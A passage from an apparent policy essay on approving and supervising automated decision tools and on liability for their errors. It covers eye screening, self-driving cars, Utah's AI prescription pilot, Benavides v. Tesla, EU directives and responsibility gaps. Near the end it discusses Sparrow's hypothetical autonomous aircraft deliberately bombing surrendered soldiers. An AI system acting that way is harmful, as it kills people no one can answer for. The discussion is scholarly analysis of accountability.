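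The test missed one case in eight, but the trial did not measure how well doctors would have done with the same patients, so it does not show whether the test is worse than a doctor. Many of those patients might otherwise have had no examination. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* attributes low screening rates to a shortage of ophthalmologists, patients who do not attend and doctors who do not refer them.

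The conditions for approval were unusually good. The software answers one narrow question, experts can establish the right answer, and the yearly test gives another chance to catch what the last one missed. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a category for such software, and other companies have followed. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective trials of a competing system with more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the system.

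The benefits tool has some of the same advantages, because experts can also work out what a claimant should have received. But nobody automatically reviews a refused claim a year later. An approving body could require the agency to recheck a sample of refusals each month, which would serve a similar purpose.

### Cars whose drivers may look away

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by changing the legal position of the human. Once the Act is fully in force, the transport secretary will be able to authorise cars that pass its test for self-driving. The government must also publish safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are tired or drunk. A company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government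 can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person commits no offence if it speeds, runs a red light or otherwise breaks the law through its driving. Other duties remain, such as having insurance. The car may signal the user-in-charge to take over, but it must give them enough time and deal safely with the situation if they do not respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out.

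So the Act keeps a human only to respond to a clear request. That is easier than spotting a hazard the car has missed, which many Autopilot drivers failed to do. People can still fail at it, so regulators should test how quickly users who have been reading or watching a film can take control.

The Act is a precedent for the legal design, but it has no safety record yet. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said that the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. It also said that companies could run small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, earlier than planned. On that timetable, nobody in the driving seat of a private car has the immunity yet.

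### Utah withdraws its doctors in stages

Utah is testing whether an AI can renew prescriptions, and it plans to remove doctors' review in stages. In October 2025 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The division will not enforce the rules against unlicensed practice while the company keeps to the agreement, and it gives similar protection to the doctor whose name appears on a renewal. Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must report every month, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

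A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The AI checks the prescription against a database and asks about side effects, other drugs and allergies. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

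1. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues the renewal, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI issues renewals, and clinicians review a random sample.

Each phase has to show consistent safety before the next can start. According to Drug Topics (2026), the first phase covers the first 250 requests.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Department of Commerce refused the next day, arguing that the trial was still in its first phase, so a doctor was reviewing every decision and the programme was operating safely.

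This is the familiar defence of a human in the loop, but the department cited no test of whether those doctors catch errors. Whether they do also matters for the later phases, because the state measures the AI partly by how often doctors agree with it. If 5% of the AI's renewals were wrong and doctors caught 30% of those errors, they would flag only 1.5% of renewals, and the AI would look much safer than it is. A better test would be to have doctors decide the same requests without seeing the AI's answer, or to plant known errors among the renewals.

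The earlier study cited in Doctronic's proposal does not supply the missing evidence. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but deciding whether someone should stay on a long-term medicine is a different task. Several of the study's authors, including Doctronic's chief executive, also had an interest in the result.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026),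 it also considered whether the AI should have access to a patient's existing health record before it renews a prescription.

Utah's approval also cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, but that signal is much weaker than the FDA's decision on the eye test.

The state has since gone ahead with more pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists four companies, and two large health systems have signed on. The Utah Department of Commerce says such 12-month tests should produce evidence before legislators change the law permanently. The staged design suits that aim well, and the benefits agency could copy it if it first measured which errors its caseworkers catch.

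### Regulators that are captured, short of staff or slow

A regulator that works closely with an industry may come to share the industry's views. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest. Prior approval failed partly because the examiners accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots, the system's human overseers, would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

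The risk of capture is a strong reason to divide the work among several bodies. An outside laboratory can run the tests, as the Wisconsin reading centre did for the eye trial, and publication lets rival experts look for mistakes. Green's public stage gives opponents a formal chance to object. Utah's AI office both grants the waivers and judges the results. It has invited the medical board to review the data, and its judgments would be more credible if the board could also publish its own assessment. None of these measures guarantees independence, but under self-assessment the company alone decides.

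Expertise is harder to secure. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence fees could pay for it, and concede that the bodies the EU relies on for technical standards are not yet equipped to judge questions of civil rights. They would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, possibly those involving systems that affect more than a million people. But they warn that a small start-up can sell a dangerous product, such as software that scores students, so it seems better to choose which systems to license first by the harm a wrong decision can do. Placing the burden of proof on applicants also helps a small regulator, which can refuse an application with poor evidence without having to find the system's faults.

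Delay harms people if the tool is better than what it would replace. If caseworkers alone make 8,000 errors a year and the tool makes 5,000, each month a regulator spends reviewing the tool leads to about 250 more wrong decisions. If caseworkers make only 4,000, each month of review prevents about 83. The regulator will not know which case it faces until it has some results, so it should ask for the caseworkers' error rate first and review the more promising tools sooner.

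Acting late also causes harm. Malgieri and Pasquale recall that Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, after many people had come to depend on it. Some were distressed to lose it. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers would have a similar problem if a regulator took its tool away.

### When the system changes after approval

Regulators approve a particular version of a system, but providers update software constantly. For one later version of the eye test, the manufacturer submitted no new clinical data. It relied on the original trial, software checks and a study showing that untrained operators could take good enough pictures, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA documents.

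A bigger change led to a new study. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version that works with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. Researchers tested it at eight primary care sites in 2023, with FDA advice on the design. The company paid for the study, and the researchers registered their plan 26 days after they began enrolling patients, although they should have done so before.

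The pre-agreed change plan lies between these two. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to accept such plans. When a manufacturer applies for approval, it can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they pose. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes later without a new application. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, systems that keep learning after sale do not need a new assessment for changes the provider specified at the first one.

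The benefits tool will need an update every year, when payment rates change. A plan could require the provider to test each new version on several thousand claims with known answers, and to withhold the update if wrongful refusals rise above a stated level. The regulator should keep those claims secret so that the provider can't adjust the tool until it passes. Extending the tool to disability benefits or switching to a different underlying model would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

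A plan of this kind does not help when the tool stays the same but the claimants change. A factory closure might bring in thousands of people with redundancy payments, which the tool has rarely seen. Only monitoring would reveal such a change, so the approval should require the agency to have experts recheck a random sample of decisions every month.

### Errors too rare for a trial

Some failures are so rare that a trial may not include a single one. Suppose the regulator worries that the tool will record a living claimant as dead and stop every payment. In a trial of 3,000 independent cases, this never happens. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

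(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The regulator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases. With 100,000 claims a year, the tool might still cut off 100 living people annually. To bring the bound down to one person a year, the regulator would need about 300,000 cases without a failure, or three years of claims. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. Even if none of the 250 prescriptions in Utah's first phase had a serious mistake, the bound would be about 1.2%.

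The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. Software repeats its mistakes, so 3,000 similar claims may test only the same few rules. The overall figure can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 1% of claimants are foster carers, the trial includes about 30 of them, and finding no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in that group.

This is the best argument for keeping someone to review every case. But the reviewer has to be able to recognise the failure, and the agency's caseworkers missed 70% of errors that were far more common. An automatic rule will usually do better at catching failures that somebody has anticipated. For example, the agency could prevent the tool from stopping payments after a reported death until someone had confirmed the death with the registry.

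The approving body can limit how many people an unforeseen failure reaches by starting the tool on a small share of claims and leaving out groups that the trial hardly covered. Caseworkers would keep deciding the foster carers' claims while the tool processed copies. At 1,000 such claims a year, the agency would have 300 results in less than four months. If none showed a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group would fall to about 1%.

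## What would strict liability on providers change?

Even an approved tool will make some mistakes. When the benefits agency's tool wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant bears the loss unless a court or the agency makes someone else pay. Strict liability would make the provider pay. Regulators would not have to find every fault in advance, because a provider that pays for each error has its own reason to look for improvements that cost less than the harm they prevent.

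### From negligence to strict liability

Most claims for compensation rest on negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, did not take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Tschider points out that courts have not settled what reasonable care means for a company that builds or uses AI, so a claimant has to establish the standard before proving that the company fell short of it.

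Courts often judge what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, its cost has to be compared with the part of the expected loss that it would prevent.

The formula works badly when the precaution is a person checking an AI. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool because it finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see. No amount of spending would let a doctor verify its output, so B is in effect infinite and failing to catch an error is not negligent. The patient may then have no claim against the doctor, and still has to prove that somebody else was careless.

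Product liability shifts attention from the maker's conduct to the product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can lie in the assembly of one item, in the design of the whole line, or in inadequate warnings. Most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of making it safer, which is close to the Hand formula. Many also distinguish products from services, and a benefits tool that the agency uses over the internet might count as a service. The claimant would then have to prove negligence instead.

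Full strict liability also removes the need to prove a defect. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, explains that the claimant has to show only that the system caused the harm, and that the usual defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. Botero Arcila, in *AI Liability in Europe*, notes that legislators often responded to trains and motor vehicles in this way, on the principle that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should pay for its accidents.

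### How an overseer can shield the provider

Tschider's argument that overseers act as liability shields rests on two features of American law. One is comparative fault, under which a court divides responsibility by percentage and reduces the damages accordingly. A minority of states keep an older, harsher rule, contributory negligence, under which a claimant even slightly at fault recovers nothing. The more supervision a company demands from a person, the more ways that person can be at fault.

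Tesla's manual tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road at all times and never depend on the automatic steering to choose a path. When drivers or their families sued, Tesla replied that the driver had caused the crash. Justine Hsu sued after her car swerved into a kerb and the airbag broke her jaw. She lost on every claim in 2023. According to Botero Arcila, the jury blamed the accident on her distraction.

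The other feature is the contract. In Tschider's sample clause, a manufacturer that uses robots promises to cover any claim against the robotics company that results from not following the manual's requirements. If the manual requires constant supervision, almost any accident can count as a failure to supervise. Courts rarely strike down such terms. The benefits tool's manual could likewise require caseworkers to verify every result, and the contract could make the agency pay whenever they miss an error, although the agency's own test shows that they miss most errors.

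Tschider would have courts refuse to enforce contract terms that move liability to an individual, who usually knows less about the system than anyone else in the chain. A company that expects someone else to pay also has less reason to test its product. Tschider would limit strict liability to systems that keep learning after sale and to uses that the law defines as high-risk. For other systems, claimants would still have to prove a design defect, but under easier rules of evidence.

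The overseer's fault protects the provider less when the victim is someone else. A claimant who filled in the form correctly is not at fault, so a court can divide the blame only between the provider and the agency. But in some places each defendant pays only its own share, and the provider's share may be small.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows how this division works. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly hurt.

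McGee settled with the victims' side. Tesla went to trial, arguing that McGee alone was at fault and that the car had no defect. In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee. CBT News calls it the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash.

The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129m. Tesla's third came to $42.6m, of which $19.5m was for Benavides's estate and $23.1m for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200m in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

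Tesla appealed, and in July a coalition of business groups asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The groups argue that the verdict would force carmakers to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

McGee's inattention was about as plain as an overseer's failure can be, but it did not clear Tesla of liability. It did cut the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds. The punitive damages more than offset this reduction, but courts reserve them for conduct much worse than an ordinary design mistake, so most providers will not expect to pay them.

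A carmaker can also give up the shield voluntarily. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving autonomously, and Mercedes-Benz has made a more qualified promise about Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. These promises, like the immunity that British law will give the person in the driving seat, cover systems that let the driver look away. Neither company made such a promise for a Level 2 system, where the driver is supposed to catch the car's mistakes.

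### Would the provider fix the tool?

Suppose that the law covers financial losses like those of benefits claimants, and that each of the tool's 5,000 yearly errors costs its victim €1,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the caseworkers approve everything, so the losses total €5m a year. The provider could spend €2m a year on better data and testing, which would halve the errors and prevent €2.5m in losses. The fix is therefore worth making, and a provider that refuses to make it is careless under the Hand formula.

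Whether the provider makes the fix depends on how much of the €2.5m saving it would receive. If its contract and the caseworkers' approvals leave it with only 20% of the losses, the fix would save it €0.5m, so it would not spend the €2m. Bearing a third of the losses, which was Tesla's share before punitive damages, would not make the fix worthwhile for the provider either.

Under strict liability, the provider's saving depends on the share of victims who claim, *s*. The fix pays for itself only if

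s × €2.5m > €2m, so s > 80%

| Rule and share of victims who claim | What the fix saves the provider | Does it make the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider bears 20% of all losses | €0.5m | No |
| Strict liability, 40% claim | €1.0m | No |
| Negligence, all claim and three quarters can prove their case | €1.9m | No |
| Strict liability, 90% claim | €2.25m | Yes |
| Strict liability, all claim | €2.5m | Yes |

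The negligence row assumes that claimants have to prove that the provider should have made the fix and that it would have prevented the error that harmed them. Strict liability removes that burden, which is its main advantage in this example. It would still not lead the provider to make every possible improvement. If the fix cost €3m, the provider would do better to leave the tool alone and compensate the victims.

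Strict liability would also stop the provider from using the caseworker's approval to avoid liability, while letting it gain from any error the caseworker caught. Raising the detection rate from 30% to 40% would prevent another 500 errors and save up to €0.5m, so the provider would have a reason to build a better screen and test whether it works.

The 80% threshold is the weak point, because few people hire a lawyer over €1,000 and many never learn that a decision was wrong. Botero Arcila describes how the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that helped it falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. The authority had used the system since 2013, but the system's bias became apparent only in 2019. Even the officials who reviewed the flagged cases had no information about why the system had given those cases a high risk score.

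Legislators could make up for missing claims in several ways. Class actions let many small claimants share one lawyer. If only 40% of victims claim, a court could award each claimant two and a half times their loss, which would restore the provider's full incentive to prevent errors but overpay some victims while others got nothing. A simpler method is available for the benefits tool. If experts already recheck a random sample of decisions every month, the agency can estimate the total number of errors and charge the provider for all of them. It can then pay the victims it finds and use the rest of the money to look for others.

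### What European law will cover

European law is about to make claims against software companies easier, but not for people in the claimants' position. Member states must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A company cannot use a contract to avoid its liability to an injured person under the directive.

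The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but Bauer notes that the directive adds duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that the defendant can rebut. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

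Hacker applied similar presumptions from the 2022 draft to a hypothetical case. A face recognition system mistakes a woman for a bank robber, and the resulting freeze on her assets leaves her with eviction costs and late-payment penalties. Naming the wrong person is arguably an obvious malfunction, so she would not need an expert to search the training data for the cause. A wrong credit score is much harder to challenge, because nobody knows what the right score would have been. The benefits tool is more like the face recognition system, because the rules usually determine what each person should have received.

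The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to limit its liability by blaming the overseer. Under both the draft that Botero Arcila analysed and the final text, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A victim's own fault can still reduce the damages. Botero Arcila imagines a driver whose car hands back control less than a second before a crash. The manufacturer might pay less if the driver was not paying attention. But if nobody could have reacted in time, the driver was not at fault, and the short warning might itself be evidence of a defect.

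Lawyers often call this strict liability because the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless, but Hacker thinks the label is mostly a fiction. A maker is liable for a faulty individual item however careful it was, but AI systems rarely fail because of a fault in one copy. Claimants usually complain about the design or the warnings. To show that a design was defective, a claimant normally has to show that the company should have chosen a better one, which amounts to showing that it broke a duty of care. The company can generally also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The provider of the benefits tool could therefore argue that software that is right in 95% of cases has no defect, and the claimants would have to answer with evidence about the €2m fix.

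They would not get that far, because the directive does not cover their kind of loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for work. Neither discrimination nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself. Purely financial loss is not covered, so a claimant who loses €1,000 has no claim, and neither would the woman in Hacker's example, whose losses are also financial. Hacker had criticised the draft for this gap, which leaves out the typical harm from AI in hiring, lending and insurance, areas where the EU itself sees high risks.

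### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was supposed to help with such harms. It would have kept each country's fault-based rules but let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. If a provider had broken certain duties under the AI Act, including the duty to design for effective oversight, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

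The proposal's fifteenth recital, part of the explanatory preamble, excluded cases in which the AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that harm in such cases is easy to trace to that person. Botero Arcila objects that people often defer to the machine, and that the exclusion would have rewarded companies for designing systems in which a human only appeared to be in control. The directive would have covered the benefits tool if no caseworker approved its refusals, but having a caseworker approve each one might have exempted the provider.

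Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, consider the proposal inadequate for a different reason. They argue that making fault easier to prove is not enough when systems behave unpredictably, and that the risks could justify a common European rule of strict liability.

Botero Arcila's main concern is harm to fundamental rights. Liability law normally requires damage, but if a tool rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she may be unable to show that she would otherwise have got the job. Countries also differ on when to compensate someone for an injury that cost them no money. Botero Arcila would extend the new disclosure rules and presumptions to other procedures that protect rights, so that victims could use them even where a claim for damages would fail. For now, a European benefits claimant has to rely on national law or on Article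 82 of the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of that regulation. An Article 82 claim would usually be against the agency, because it decides how to use the claimant's data.

### American bills pull in both directions

Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 show how far legislators disagree. One of them, the AI LEAD Act from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. That would settle whether software is a product, but in most cases claimants would still have to argue about defects.

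Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would write the overseer's role as a liability shield into law. If a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI tool while serving a client, the developer would be immune from many civil claims, provided it had published certain information about the tool. The professional would remain responsible. Such immunity makes sense only if professionals can use the published information to recognise errors, and the experiments with radiologists are a reason to test that before granting it.

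California and Texas have already passed AI laws that affect liability, though neither law imposes full strict liability. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault, such as the person supervising the system. Texas gives companies a defence under its AI statute if they follow a recognised risk-management framework.

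### Which systems should face strict liability?

Hacker would impose full strict liability only on high-risk systems that would harm nobody if they worked perfectly. A perfect self-driving car or diagnostic tool would injure nobody, so the makers of these systems should pay for whatever harm they cause. But even with perfect credit-scoring and recruitment systems, banks would refuse many applicants and employers would reject most candidates. If everyone turned down could claim compensation, the makers would have to pay for correct decisions too.

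As a rough test, Hacker suggests asking whether a considerable share of outputs, say more than 20%, would harm someone even if every prediction were right. If a high-risk system met this test, the court would presume a defect or carelessness and a causal link. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the system worked properly and the harm was justified.

If the rules require the agency to refuse 30% of claims, the benefits tool falls into this second group. But the reason for the lighter rule hardly applies to it. A tribunal can establish whether a claimant was entitled to the money, so the law could make the provider pay only for wrong refusals. In recruitment there is often no right answer, so Hacker's presumption is more useful there.

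Htin prefers to rebuild negligence around duties that a court can check. A deployer would have to design the overseer's work around what people can do, for instance by training staff on the system's failures. A developer would have to show that its system was robust. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both companies would have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

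This would give companies more certainty and victims an easier start than ordinary negligence would. But a company can complete every step of a risk-management process and still decide against a worthwhile improvement. If following the framework protects the benefits tool's provider from claims, the €2m fix saves it nothing. Htin also argues that strict liability suits changing systems badly because it tests for a defect only once. That is a fair criticism of traditional product liability, but full strict liability does not test for defects at all. Hacker counts the lack of a test as an advantage, since courts do not have to keep updating technical standards as systems change.

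*Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, presents Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta's article on Spanish and French law. The article sets four conditions for an overseer to have actual control: access to relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. An overseer's signature does not prove any of them. But an overseer's lack of control does not automatically make the provider liable. A court has to determine who controlled the conditions that mattered and whether the poor oversight caused the harm.

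For the benefits agency, this would mean asking why the caseworkers missed an error. The likelier defendant would be the agency if managers gave them too many claims, or the provider if the tool hid the income figure it had used. Causation would be hard to prove, since even good caseworkers miss some errors, but courts can sometimes compensate victims for a lost chance. If proper working conditions would have raised the detection rate from 30% to 70%, each victim lost a 40% chance of a correction, worth €400 of the €1,000. This divides responsibility more fairly than a rule that always blames one party, but investigating the workplace could easily cost more than €400.

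### Withdrawn tools, empty companies and careless agencies

The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. Htin calls such liability a tax and worries especially about open-source developers, who give their software away and cannot control its use. In the benefits example, the tax would be modest. After the fix, the provider would pay €2m for the improvement and €2.5m in compensation, or €45 for each of the 100,000 claims. If the tool saves the agency more than that per claim, the provider can raise its price and stay in business. If it saves less, the tool was profitable only because claimants bore the losses from its errors.

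The objection is stronger where the tool replaces something worse. If caseworkers alone would make 8,000 errors a year, claimants would lose €8m, but the agency might not have to pay any of it. It could then avoid the €45 by going back to caseworkers, and claimants would lose €5.5m more than with the improved tool. Botero Arcila cites a proposal by the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst that would help, under which an organisation that gives a sophisticated task to an AI would face the same liability as one that gives it to a human assistant. For the benefits agency, equal treatment would mean compensating claimants for wrong refusals whoever made them.

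Insolvency is a more serious problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose every victim claims and the provider has €3m and no insurance. If it does nothing, it owes €5m and goes bankrupt. If it pays for the fix, it has €1m left, owes €2.5m and still goes bankrupt. The fix would leave it better off only if it started with more than €4.5m. Compulsory insurance would protect the victims and might restore the incentive, since an insurer can charge less for a safer tool. But Bauer reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so some providers may struggle to find cover.

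Hacker would subsidise insurance for small companies and cap liability to make it insurable. A €3m cap on the provider's total liability would remove its reason to make the fix, just as having only €3m does, but a cap on each claim would not, as long as it was above the typical loss. For defects that nobody could have discovered, Hacker proposes a European compensation fund, with smaller payments to victims who were careless themselves.

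Strict liability on the provider can also make the agency careless. Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, cited by Botero Arcila, argue in an analysis of the law and economics of AI liability that such a rule gives producers good incentives but gives deployers and victims too little reason to take care. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would therefore divide liability between developers and deployers, depending on how often the system is used and where the harm originates.

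Liability for the benefits tool could be divided this way, with the provider paying for the tool's errors and the agency paying for the caseworkers'. In the larger test, 5,400 decisions were wrong after review. The tool had made 3,500 of those errors, and caseworkers had introduced the other 1,900 by changing correct results. But this split would tempt the provider to design a screen that encouraged caseworkers to disagree with the tool, because the provider would save money on every error they caught while the agency paid for every error they added. The contract should therefore make each side pay part of the cost of both kinds of error.

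The provider should also be able to recover money from an agency that enters wrong data, ignores updates or uses the tool for benefits it was not built for. It should not be able to recover money merely because a caseworker missed an error, since that would again let the provider use human review to avoid liability. The claimant should be paid before the provider and the agency settle their shares.

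Compensation also cannot undo an eviction or a death. The prospect of paying it may still prevent some of these harms, if the company expects to be held liable and can afford to pay. A start-up likely to fail within two years may meet neither condition. Regulators therefore need the power to keep a system out of use before anyone is harmed when a single error could kill someone.

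## Who is accountable if no overseer signs the decision?

A claimant who receives compensation from the provider may still want to know who refused the claim and whether that person did anything wrong. If a caseworker signs every decision, there is somebody to ask. The caseworker has a duty to look at the file, and a manager can demand reasons for the decision, which gives the caseworker a motive to take care.

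Without caseworkers, everyone else involved has an excuse for a wrong refusal. The provider never saw the claim, the head of the agency relied on the regulator's approval, and the regulator approved the tool rather than the individual refusal. This leaves an accountability gap, because the claimant has been harmed and no person or body can fairly be held responsible. Greater accuracy would not close the gap. If the provider halved the tool's errors, 2,500 claimants a year would still receive a wrong decision that no individual had made.

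### Compensation, explanation and blame

Answering for a harm can mean paying for it, explaining it, or deserving blame and punishment for it. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, gives the example of a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver deserves the blame, pays compensation and goes to prison. When a fairly independent machine causes the injury, the blame, compensation and punishment may fall to different people, and some of them may fall to nobody.

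Compensation is the easiest form of accountability to provide without an overseer, because strict liability and insurance funds can pay it even if nobody did anything wrong. Someone who took no part in the decision, such as an analyst with access to the tool's records, can also explain it. But nobody can deserve blame on someone else's behalf. Danaher reserves punishment for people who intended the harm, were reckless about it or were grossly negligent rather than merely careless. The objection to abandoning the overseer is therefore much stronger for blame than for compensation.

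### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) makes the philosophical version of the objection in *The responsibility gap*. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. The operator is therefore responsible for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer for malfunctions.

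A machine that keeps learning after sale upsets this division, because neither party can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and learning by trial and error inherently involves occasional mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

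In a footnote he rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. A clinic that had an expert to check every result would not need the software. The benefits agency does have caseworkers, but they would be taking responsibility for errors that they mostly miss.

The gap is narrower for the benefits tool than for the lift. The tool does not learn between updates, and the agency knows from testing that about 5,000 decisions a year will be wrong. The agency cannot tell in advance which claimants will suffer, but an official who switches the tool on knowing that figure has chosen to accept those errors and can reasonably be expected to defend the choice.

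Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong target. And the more the system learns from experience, the less they control it, much as parents lose control of children who have left home.
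- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, but if it really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control that choice.
- The machine cannot suffer in a way that would make any treatment of it a punishment.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for each death, since killing people when no one can treats them "like vermin". It would therefore be wrong to use weapons whose killings no one can take responsibility for. He grants that requiring a human to approve each attack avoids the problem for a while, but expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up. He also doubts that approval settles who is responsible even now. A pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile relies on the software that classified it, and if the software was wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

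Two replies identify people who could be held accountable. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people and can do the same for autonomous weapons. Both proposals would give a victim's family someone to question. But accepting blame in advance does not make a general guilty of an atrocity that nobody could foresee, although the general can deserve blame for accepting the risk without good evidence.

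### The desire to punish someone

Danaher's "retribution gap" arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. People who suffer harm look for a culprit, and experiments suggest that they want the punishment to match what the culprit deserves. Machines will cause more harm as they take on more work, but a machine is not a fit target for blame. Often its makers are not either, because they could not foresee what it would do or because each member of a large team contributed only a little.

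Danaher concedes that a strict believer in just deserts might see no problem here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. But people whose desire to punish goes unmet may pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that gives them no culprit. Danaher also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to focus less on retribution. For the benefits agency, scapegoating is the most pressing danger, and keeping a caseworker's signature on every refusal makes it worse, because angry claimants and politicians will always have a named person to blame.

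### Must some decisions stay with a person?

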